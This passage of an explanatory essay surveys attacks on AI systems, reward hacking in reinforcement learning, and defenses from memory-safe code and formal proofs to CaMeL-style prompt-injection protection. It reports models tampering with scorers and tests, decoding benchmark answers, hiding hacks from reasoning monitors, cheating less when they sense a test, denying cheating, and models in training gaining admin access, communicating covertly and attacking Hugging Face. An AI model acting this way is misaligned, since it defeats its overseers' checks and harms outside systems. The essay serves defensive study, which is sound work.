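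A company also has to check that a later update hasn't undone the improvement. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 5.76% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% succeeded against Fable 5.1, a minor update. The success rate of single-message persuasion, which needed the fewest resources of any attack in the study, rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was more willing to answer in general, which explains much of the increase for one other method but not for persuasion.

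The same study found that disguising the wording of requests had almost stopped working, with no more than 0.2% of attempts succeeding in campaigns of 50,000. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded far more often, so a test that relied on the older disguises would have made all these models look nearly unbreakable.

### Variants and new ideas

The Go experiments show most clearly how little a model may learn from each attack. All nine adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' loop exploited rings. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but a novice who understands the idea can defend against all of them. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, and could still beat the earlier ones, but it kept losing to new variants.

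Suppose a weakness has 10,000 variants. If training on one also protects against 1,000 similar ones, ten well-chosen rounds could be enough. If it protects against only ten, the developer needs a thousand rounds. Go has an enormous number of possible ring positions, because rings can differ in size, in the space they enclose and in how they connect to surrounding stones. Nine rounds were too few for KataGo, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

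Tseng and colleagues think it may still be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it on enough different attacks. They recommend looking for more efficient ways to find attacks, and training each program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Both would widen the search, but neither guarantees that it will find the next new kind of attack.

The gift attack was such an idea. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. Years of self-play had not corrected this mistake, and there was no reason to expect training on rings to correct it.

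The researchers found it by taking an early version of the adversary, which had not yet fully learned the cyclic attack, and training that version against the December 2023 KataGo. They hoped that this would encourage exploration. When they trained the same early version against the nine-round program, it found another ring attack. An automated search tends to settle on the first weakness that wins games, so it may never find the others while one familiar flaw remains easy to exploit.

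## Reward hacks found during training

The researchers who trained adversaries against KataGo were looking for its flaws. Developers train a language model to improve at its tasks, but training reinforces whatever scores well, so it also searches for flaws in the scoring.

### Training as a search

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of tests, a program that checks a final answer, or another language model. Researchers call one attempt an episode. GRPO, a common training method, works like this:

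1. Pick a task and have the model attempt it several times, say eight.
2. Score every attempt.
3. Compare each score with the average for the group.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts like the above-average ones become more likely and attempts like the below-average ones become less likely.
5. Repeat with new tasks.

The search space is everything the model might write, and the success signal is the score. The model has to try a hack before training can reinforce it. The table shows how likely the model is to try one in a run of one million episodes.

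| How often the model tries the hack | Expected tries | Chance of at least one try |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| Once in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Once in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Once in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A developer who sees no hacking in a million episodes may have a sound grader, or a badly flawed one whose exploit the model never found. If the model had a 1% chance of finding the exploit in that many episodes, training ten times as long would raise the chance to about 10%.

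### How many successes a hack needs

One success during training usually changes a model very little. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems and used seven other language models as graders. Some graders accepted nonsense, and one marked a single opening brace as correct for 63% of the problems.

Lyu and colleagues expected a hack to spread according to how many rewards it earned in each training step. They call this number its exposure:

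exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*.

A hack earns *N* × *p* × *a* rewards per step on average, where *N* is the number of attempts in a step, *p* is the share of attempts that use the hack, and *a* is the share of those that the grader accepts. If *N* is 256, a hack that the model tries 2% of the time and the grader accepts 40% of the time earns about two rewards per step. A hack that the model tries only 0.2% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time earns about one reward every two steps. The first hack is therefore more likely to cause trouble first, even though the second exploits a worse flaw in the grader.

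A hack took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the hack with the highest exposure took off first. The hack that the grader accepted most often took off first in only six of those runs. Hacks took off after 234 to 804 rewarded attempts, and none that started below about two rewards per step took off within the 300 steps of training. A hack that comes up ten times in a million episodes would therefore appear but probably not take off.

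These numbers come from one small model. Lyu and colleagues planted the hacks by training the model on examples of them, because the original model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts.

Small models can also find hacks without planted examples. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) presents three environments in which Qwen3-4B did so. In one, the model learned to replace the tests meant to check its code, in another to agree with a patient's wrong guess about a diagnosis, and in the third to pad biographies with false facts. A coding run had about 100,000 attempts, so these searches took fairly little compute.

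The model had a clue in the coding environment. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used the same kind of loophole and describes a prompt that names the testing function. A model that knows the name needs to try far fewer approaches than one that must guess how its code will be checked.

A hack also spreads faster if it tends to appear in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders a known bias and recorded when the model began to exploit it. On one set of tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful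 ones. In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it so rarely wrote answers that would have earned the bonus.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with success, whether or not it causes the success.

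### Why hard problems encourage hacking

GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when the other attempts at the same problem fail. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the only success in a group of eight gets 2.47, while each success gets 0.35 if seven of the eight succeed.

A hack that fools the grader on a problem the model can't solve gets seven times as much reinforcement as one that appears alongside six correct solutions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, hacking increased sharply only on hard problems, even though some hacks on easy problems initially earned far more than two rewards per step. Wong and colleagues likewise found that including easier problems reduced hacking.

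The order of the training problems also affects how soon hacking begins. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on coding problems, averaging about 59,000 attempts and 28 hours of GPU time each. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. They suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct solutions compete with a hack.

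More attempts per problem can also make hacking start sooner. If the model tries a hack 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including the hack at least once, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

Deng and colleagues also found that the model that hacked more at the start didn't always begin hacking habitually sooner. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, which came from comparing hacks within the same run. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and training methods, which can change how quickly any hack spreads.

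### Models that reason about the grader

The threshold table assumes that models find hacks by chance, but a capable model can work one out. Suppose a model considers how its grader works in one episode out of 1,000, and one time in ten this leads it to a particular hack. It will try that hack about 100 times in a million episodes. A model that could only find the same hack by chance, once in 100 million episodes, would almost certainly never try it in that million. When the model being trained supplies the insight, instead of a human attacker, a few attempts may be enough.

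*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, gives early examples from tests of OpenAI's o3 model on programming and research tasks. Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. On another task, it changed how the scorer compared two results so that any answer would match.

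o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on a large set of tasks called HCAST. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 hacked every time. METR thinks the main reason may be that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different software.

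o3 often had the information to recognize what it was doing. When METR asked whether its first plan matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. Instructions made little difference, according to the results that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces from METR. On one task, METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack |
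|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs.

METR was testing o3, not training it, so the model received no reward for a high score. Its hacks are evidence of a habit that earlier training probably reinforced. Outsiders can't tell how much of that habit came from reasoning and how much from a vast number of rewarded attempts, so a hack that looks insight-heavy in a test may have taken a long search to learn.

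Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what o3 did during training when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly favored the reward over the instructions.

### Hacks that researchers described to the model

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. The researchers taught a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant about some reward hacks, either through documents written for the purpose or through its prompt. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models, and it learned to hack them. It also began to behave badly in other settings, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

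The researchers gave the model the idea for these hacks, which raised *p* before training began, so the study doesn't show how likely a model is to find them unaided. It shows what happens once a model has learned to hack, which gives developers a reason to care about hacks that seem harmless in themselves.

Still, the setup may be less artificial than it looks. Public discussions of reward hacking, including METR's examples, can end up in later models' training data, which may then describe a hack that an earlier model needed insight to find.

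### What audits found in 2026

A developer can look for hacks by reviewing what models did. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Rogero reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieving a solution took little insight or search, since the answer already existed somewhere the model could reach.

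Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answers online and decode them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16. METR found that Opus 4.6 also attempted hacks in about 80% of its tries at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks.

Reviews like these can find only hacks that a model has already tried, and they miss some of those. When METR compared two methods, an AI reviewer caught two hacks that a check for suspiciously high scores missed, and the score check caught one that the reviewer missed. Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace these reviews. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

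Testing a grader directly can reveal flaws before any model exploits them. Lyu and colleagues sent each grader 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. One grader accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds, and another accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems. But the list came from earlier research, so the test couldn't reveal kinds of hack that nobody had thought of.

| Hack | How the model came to it | Kind of discovery |
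|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B replaces its tests | Repeated attempts, with the test function's name in the prompt | Search-heavy |
| A small model gives a grader worthless answers | Researchers planted the answers and training amplified them | Search-heavy, with a planted start |
| Anthropic's model hacks coding tasks | Documents or prompts described the hacks | Supplied by researchers |
| o3 returns the scorer's own answer | Worked out how the scorer operated | Insight-heavy in the test, but perhaps not in training |
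| Opus 4.6 decodes a benchmark's answers | Worked out which benchmark it was taking | Insight-heavy, followed by some search |
| Opus 4.8 reuses a known solution | Retrieved it | Little of either |

### Closing one loophole at a time

The obvious response to a reward hack is to fix the grader so that the hack stops working. METR prefers this to punishing the model, and suggests using a monitor to detect the hacks.

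Each repair delays reward hacking. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the step at which a hack took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Suppose a hack needs about 400 rewards to take off. One that earns four rewards per step will take off around step 100, and one that earns a single reward per step will take off around step 400. Fixing the first flaw gives the developer about 300 more steps of useful training before the second hack takes over.

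Lyu and colleagues blocked one hack with a rule in four runs. Before each run they predicted which hack would become common next, and they were right in three. Developers can therefore fix the most likely hacks in advance, at least those they have listed. They may also need to fix several at once. In three of six other runs with two planted hacks each, the second hack replaced the first because the grader accepted the second more often.

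Repairs work less well when a model can think of a way around them. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, AI agents tried other commands to get past the block. In a more serious case at OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal system for over two months to pass messages, and eventually gained administrator access. OpenAI revoked the access and repaired the flaws, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They later reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

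### Hidden tests and separate graders

Hiding the tests works against hacks that depend on knowing them. Deng and colleagues included a coding environment in which the model could see example tests and earn full marks by passing only those. Some of the model's programs simply listed the expected outputs. Such a program will fail hidden tests unless the model can guess the answers.

But hidden tests don't help if the model can replace them. In Deng and colleagues' other environment, the prompt never showed the testing function, and the model learned to write its own. A capable model may also uncover the hidden tests. According to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this on one task through its intermediate submissions.

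Developers can prevent this whole group of hacks, without knowing the specific tricks, by running the grader separately, where the model's code can't read or change it. Both o3 hacks described earlier worked because o3's code ran in the same program as the scorer. If the scorer had received only o3's output and checked it elsewhere, o3's code couldn't have found the stored answer or altered the comparison.

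Keeping an agent separate from its grader is harder when training tasks are more realistic. An agent that learns to do office work or fix software needs files, tools and often a network connection, and any of these may give it a route to the grader. The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example.

It also can't protect a grader from the answers it has to read. The grader that accepted an opening brace was a separate model that nobody had tampered with. It made a mistake, and only a better grader or a firm rule can fix that.

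### Stopping before the hack takes over

Another option is to stop training while the score still measures something useful. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large model to represent true quality, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then optimized against the graders. At first the true score rose along with the graders' scores, but with enough optimization it fell.

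They studied reinforcement learning and also a simpler kind of search, in which a model writes *n* answers and the grader picks the best. For this simpler method, they found that the gain in true quality followed

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the grader, and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (Its square is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) The gain is largest when *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, that means choosing from about 148 answers. Choosing from more makes the result worse, and at about 24 million answers the whole gain has disappeared.

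Developers rarely have a measure of true quality to watch during training, so it is hard to know when to stop. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few low-compute training runs and predicts when at least half of a larger model's attempts will be hacks. Its predictions of the typical time were off by 11.3% on average. They also used it to choose better orders for the problems, which delayed hacking by 96.6% on average and so nearly doubled the useful length of training. The simulator needs example runs with the same set of problems and a way to recognize the hack, so it can't predict a hack that nobody has seen.

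Developers can cap a model's attempts at a reward hack by stopping training early. This works when a hack needs thousands of tries to spread, but a model that can reason its way to a hack may use it from the start of training. Stopping early also loses whatever the model would have learned honestly from more training.

### Giving the model permission

Some developers try to limit the damage a hack does to the model instead of preventing the hack. In "inoculation prompting", they state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following instructions, so training reinforces obedience rather than a habit of defying the user.

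Rogero calls inoculation one of the more successful measures in Anthropic's 2025 study. Training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in casual chat but not on more complex tasks, while inoculation kept the bad behavior from spreading. Developers can also still see which graders are faulty. But nobody understands very well why inoculation works, later research has found gaps, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other defenses.

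Inoculation changes the instructions during training, when they can affect what the model learns from each reward, whereas METR told a model that was already trained not to hack and found little change. Inoculation doesn't make the model less likely to find the hack, and permission to hack could easily make it more likely.

### A penalty on what the model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often describe their hacks there. Developers may be tempted to penalize them for doing so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run that did this by accident. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

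During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in a given number of attempts, and hacks increased by 26%, as the suspicious features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
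|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks had quadrupled and mentioned ones had barely declined, but someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the words stayed about as common as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the words less common, though it is one comparison between small runs, neither of them part of a released model.

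Penalizing visible reward hacks lowers their reward, but a hack that the penalty misses keeps its full reward, so training makes it more common. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. The penalty becomes part of the grader, and any gap in what it detects is a new vulnerability that training can find.

Penalties on a model's outputs have a similar problem. Wong and colleagues found that simple penalties gave limited protection because models learned to get past the monitors, even highly accurate ones. Simulated monitors with random mistakes did as well or better, though they were right only 70% or 90% of the time. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes usually follow a pattern that training can exploit.

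Keeping a monitor's output out of the reward avoids much of this pressure. The developer can still use the monitor to find hacks and repair the grader, as METR recommends, and the model's reasoning remains useful evidence. However, the model keeps earning rewards from a hack until someone repairs the grader.

### How often current models hack

Reward hacking rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

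The best scores show that training a capable model doesn't have to produce frequent hacking, but they don't show which defense reduced it. The scores also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The added sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one added sentence. But if a model cheats less when it can tell that it is being tested, recognizable tests will understate how often it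 cheats in ordinary use.

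## Defenses that do not depend on knowing the attack

KataGo kept losing to new ring attacks after training on old ones, and fixing a grader's loopholes one at a time leaves others that a model can learn to exploit during training. Some defenses avoid this problem by making a whole class of flaws impossible or harmless, however an attacker might find one. For example, running a grader where a model's code can't reach it blocks every hack that works by tampering with the grader. Programmers have defended ordinary software this way for much longer.

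### Checking every write

Carlini and colleagues describe a real flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that resembles the picture viewer's. A file server copied up to 400 bytes of a message into a space with room for 96, overwriting neighboring memory. An outsider could use the extra 304 bytes to take complete control of the machine. The flaw was 17 years old when Mythos Preview found it.

FreeBSD's core is mostly in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to check that data will fit. In a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, every array carries its true length *n*, and a write to position *i* works like this:

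1. Compare *i* with *n*.
2. If 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, write to position *i*, which must be inside the array.
3. Otherwise, stop with an error and write nothing.

Every possible value of *i* leads to step 2 or step 3, so no input can make this code write outside the array, however many files the attacker tries or however new the attack is. A false number in the file's header doesn't help the attacker, because *n* comes from the program's own record of the array.

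The check limits the damage a mistake can do but doesn't correct the mistake. If FFmpeg's decoder had used such checks, the video with too many slices would probably still have stopped the program, but it couldn't have made the decoder write outside its memory.

### Google's figures for Android

Google has used Rust for a growing share of Android, its phone operating system. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share is now below 20% for the first time.

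Google achieved this without rewriting its old code. In 2022 it said it wanted programmers to write new code in memory-safe languages, not to convert existing code. This approach makes sense if most vulnerabilities come from recent changes, as the OSS-Fuzz records also suggest.

Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even five flaws would be only one per million lines, a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have been searching the older code for much longer.

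Adopting Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Flaws in unsafe blocks

Some programs have to handle raw memory addresses, for example to communicate with hardware. Rust allows this inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. Android's one near miss was in an unsafe block.

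Mythos Preview found a more serious example in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but one unsafe operation let a malicious customer write outside the permitted memory on the host. Carlini and colleagues say crashing the host this way would be easy, although Mythos Preview couldn't use the flaw to take it over.

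Unsafe blocks also narrow the search for memory flaws, for both attackers and defenders. They hold about 4% of Android's Rust code, so either side can skip most of the other 96%. If unsafe Rust were as faulty as C, Android's roughly 200,000 lines of it would contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the extra attention these blocks receive may partly explain the low count.

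Android's memory allocator also surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of silently overwriting data, and an attacker couldn't have exploited it.

Bounds checks don't help with flaws that involve no forbidden memory access. A memory-safe program can still show one customer another's invoice, and Mythos Preview found several login systems that let outsiders make themselves administrators. Spectre can also leak data past a bounds check that works correctly.

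### Proofs that cover every input

A machine-checked proof can rule out a wider range of mistakes, provided that someone can state precisely what the program should do. A simple statement might be:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, program *P*, running on machine model *M*, finishes without crashing.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all. A proof covers them all by using what they have in common, as the color argument does for arrangements of dominoes.

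Suppose the picture viewer copies pixels one at a time into an array that holds 1,000 and stops when its counter reaches 1,000. The counter starts at zero and rises by one with each write. Whenever it is below 1,000, the next write is inside the array. By induction, every write is inside the array, however long the file is.

Real proofs contain far too many steps for people to check reliably, so a small program called a proof checker checks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing an excellent job for language models. A model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Failed attempts make the proof more expensive but don't affect whether it is right.

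Before AI could do formal verification, few projects could afford it. The best-known verified project is seL4, an operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which Claude produced in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The researchers took 239 fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and turned each harness's expected result into a statement like the one above. Claude then had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal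 check.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Trying to prove a false statement can reveal why it is false, so a prover can find a rare bug without testing the input that triggers it.

The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs were much cheaper, but most establish only that a program doesn't crash, so a library could pass while returning the wrong answer every time.

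The proofs have other limits:

- **Input size.** They cover files under 64 MB, which is fairly generous. The file that triggers the FFmpeg bug needs to be only a little over 300 kilobytes.
- **Entry points.** They cover only what the harnesses call, so a function that fuzzers never reached may still be unproved.
- **Threads.** They assume that the program does one thing at a time. The Linux flaw that o3 found, in which two connections shared an object, would be outside such a proof.
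- **Hardware.** They apply to versions compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors.

The Anthropic team also published specifications for programs whose safety it couldn't prove, so the count of 123 libraries doesn't measure how often the method works.

Other groups have started to lift some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went well beyond crashes by proving security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's main code library, including that an attacker who steals current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

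### What a proof leaves out

The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless. The Ethereum Foundation lists similar assumptions behind another proof about RISC-V, including that the proof checker works and that the translation of the official processor manual is correct.

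In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer tested how much these gaps matter in lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on it overnight, for a total of more than 105 million runs, and found no memory flaws in the library's own code. It did find an overflow in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the library's programming language. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

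One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This is useful, but it doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker writes without the library's compressor. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the lean-zip results support their argument.

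An insight-heavy attack may exploit something that a security proof's model leaves out. A 2015 proof that a program never reads outside an array would not have stopped Spectre from leaking the program's secrets, because ordinary processor models did not include caches or speculative execution. Proofs of secrecy also usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, an assumption that failed for SIKE.

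### AI agents that plan before they read

Prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in what it reads, is much like a problem databases once had. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could add commands of their own. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command first, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as data.

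Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why separating instructions from data doesn't work inside a language model. Database commands have a grammar that separates the two, but ordinary language has none, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Software around the model therefore has to provide the separation.

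CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), provides it with two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Julie a summary of yesterday's meeting notes:

1. A planning model reads the request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarizes them and sends the summary to Julie.
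2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model might follow it and write a strange summary. But the program has no step that looks up passwords, and nothing in the notes can add one, no matter how many times an attacker rewords the instruction.

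CaMeL's labels are meant to stop a subtler attack. If the program had to take Julie's address from the notes, an attacker could replace the address without changing any of the program's steps. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on checking plans before they run, describes how the labels and CaMeL's policies guard against such substitutions.

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. An undefended agent completed 84%. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but the protected agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

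AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and fixed tests made many earlier defenses look stronger than they were. That matters less here because the protection against new steps follows from the design and doesn't depend on test results. Still, attackers might find bugs in the software or ways around its policies.

Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a related defense, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge their attack may have been weak, and they work for a company that builds such defenses. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

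### Where an agent's plan can fail

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. The researchers protected three agents with CaMeL and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database where the researchers had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the data to an outsider.

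Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap is more serious than the 0.2% suggests, because the benchmark measures only how often its own attacks happen to exploit it. An attacker who understands the gap can target it deliberately, as the researchers did.

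Planning in advance is also harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for everything the screen might show. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, whereas CaMeL kept about 92% on AgentDojo.

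An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, many plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice. An advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Their countermeasures compare several views of the screen, which makes the attack harder but still possible.

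Some useful tasks also require untrusted text to trigger an action. If a user asks an agent to add meeting requests from their email to their calendar, the emails have to affect what the agent does. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them carefully. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and recommends that reviewers examine those exceptions most closely.

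### Why nobody can prove that a model won't answer

CaMeL controls what an agent does, but some harm involves no forbidden action. A malicious document can lead to a misleading summary that the user believes, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this. Jailbreaks are even further outside its scope. If a user asks how to make a poison, the request comes from the person the system trusts, and the plan is just to answer it.

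A bounds check prevents out-of-bounds writes by testing whether an index *i* is less than the array's length *n*. A similar defense against jailbreaks would have to guarantee that the model's answer to every prompt is not harmful, but nobody has a definition of "harmful" that a program could apply in the same way.

One difficulty is that the same answer can be harmful or harmless depending on who receives it. A nurse and a poisoner may both find the same answer about a drug's lethal dose useful. Several answers can also cause harm together even if each is harmless alone.

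Developers can use substitutes for the missing definition, but each has gaps. A list of banned phrases is exact, but an answer can express the same information in other words. A classifier can recognize meaning, but it makes mistakes. Even if someone proved that no answer could reach a user without approval from Anthropic's classifiers, attackers could still look for harmful answers that the classifiers approve.

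A company can still set firm limits on an agent's actions. For example, it can prevent an agent from buying chemicals, because a purchase is a specific event that software can block, but it has no equally firm way to prevent the agent from explaining how to use the chemicals.

### Sandboxes and other layers

A sandbox gives a program only the access it needs. This limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, so it can help even against flaws nobody has anticipated. For example, a sandboxed picture viewer might be allowed to open one file and draw on the screen, but not to use the network or read other files. An attacker who takes over the viewer can see the picture but can't steal the user's passwords without also escaping the sandbox.

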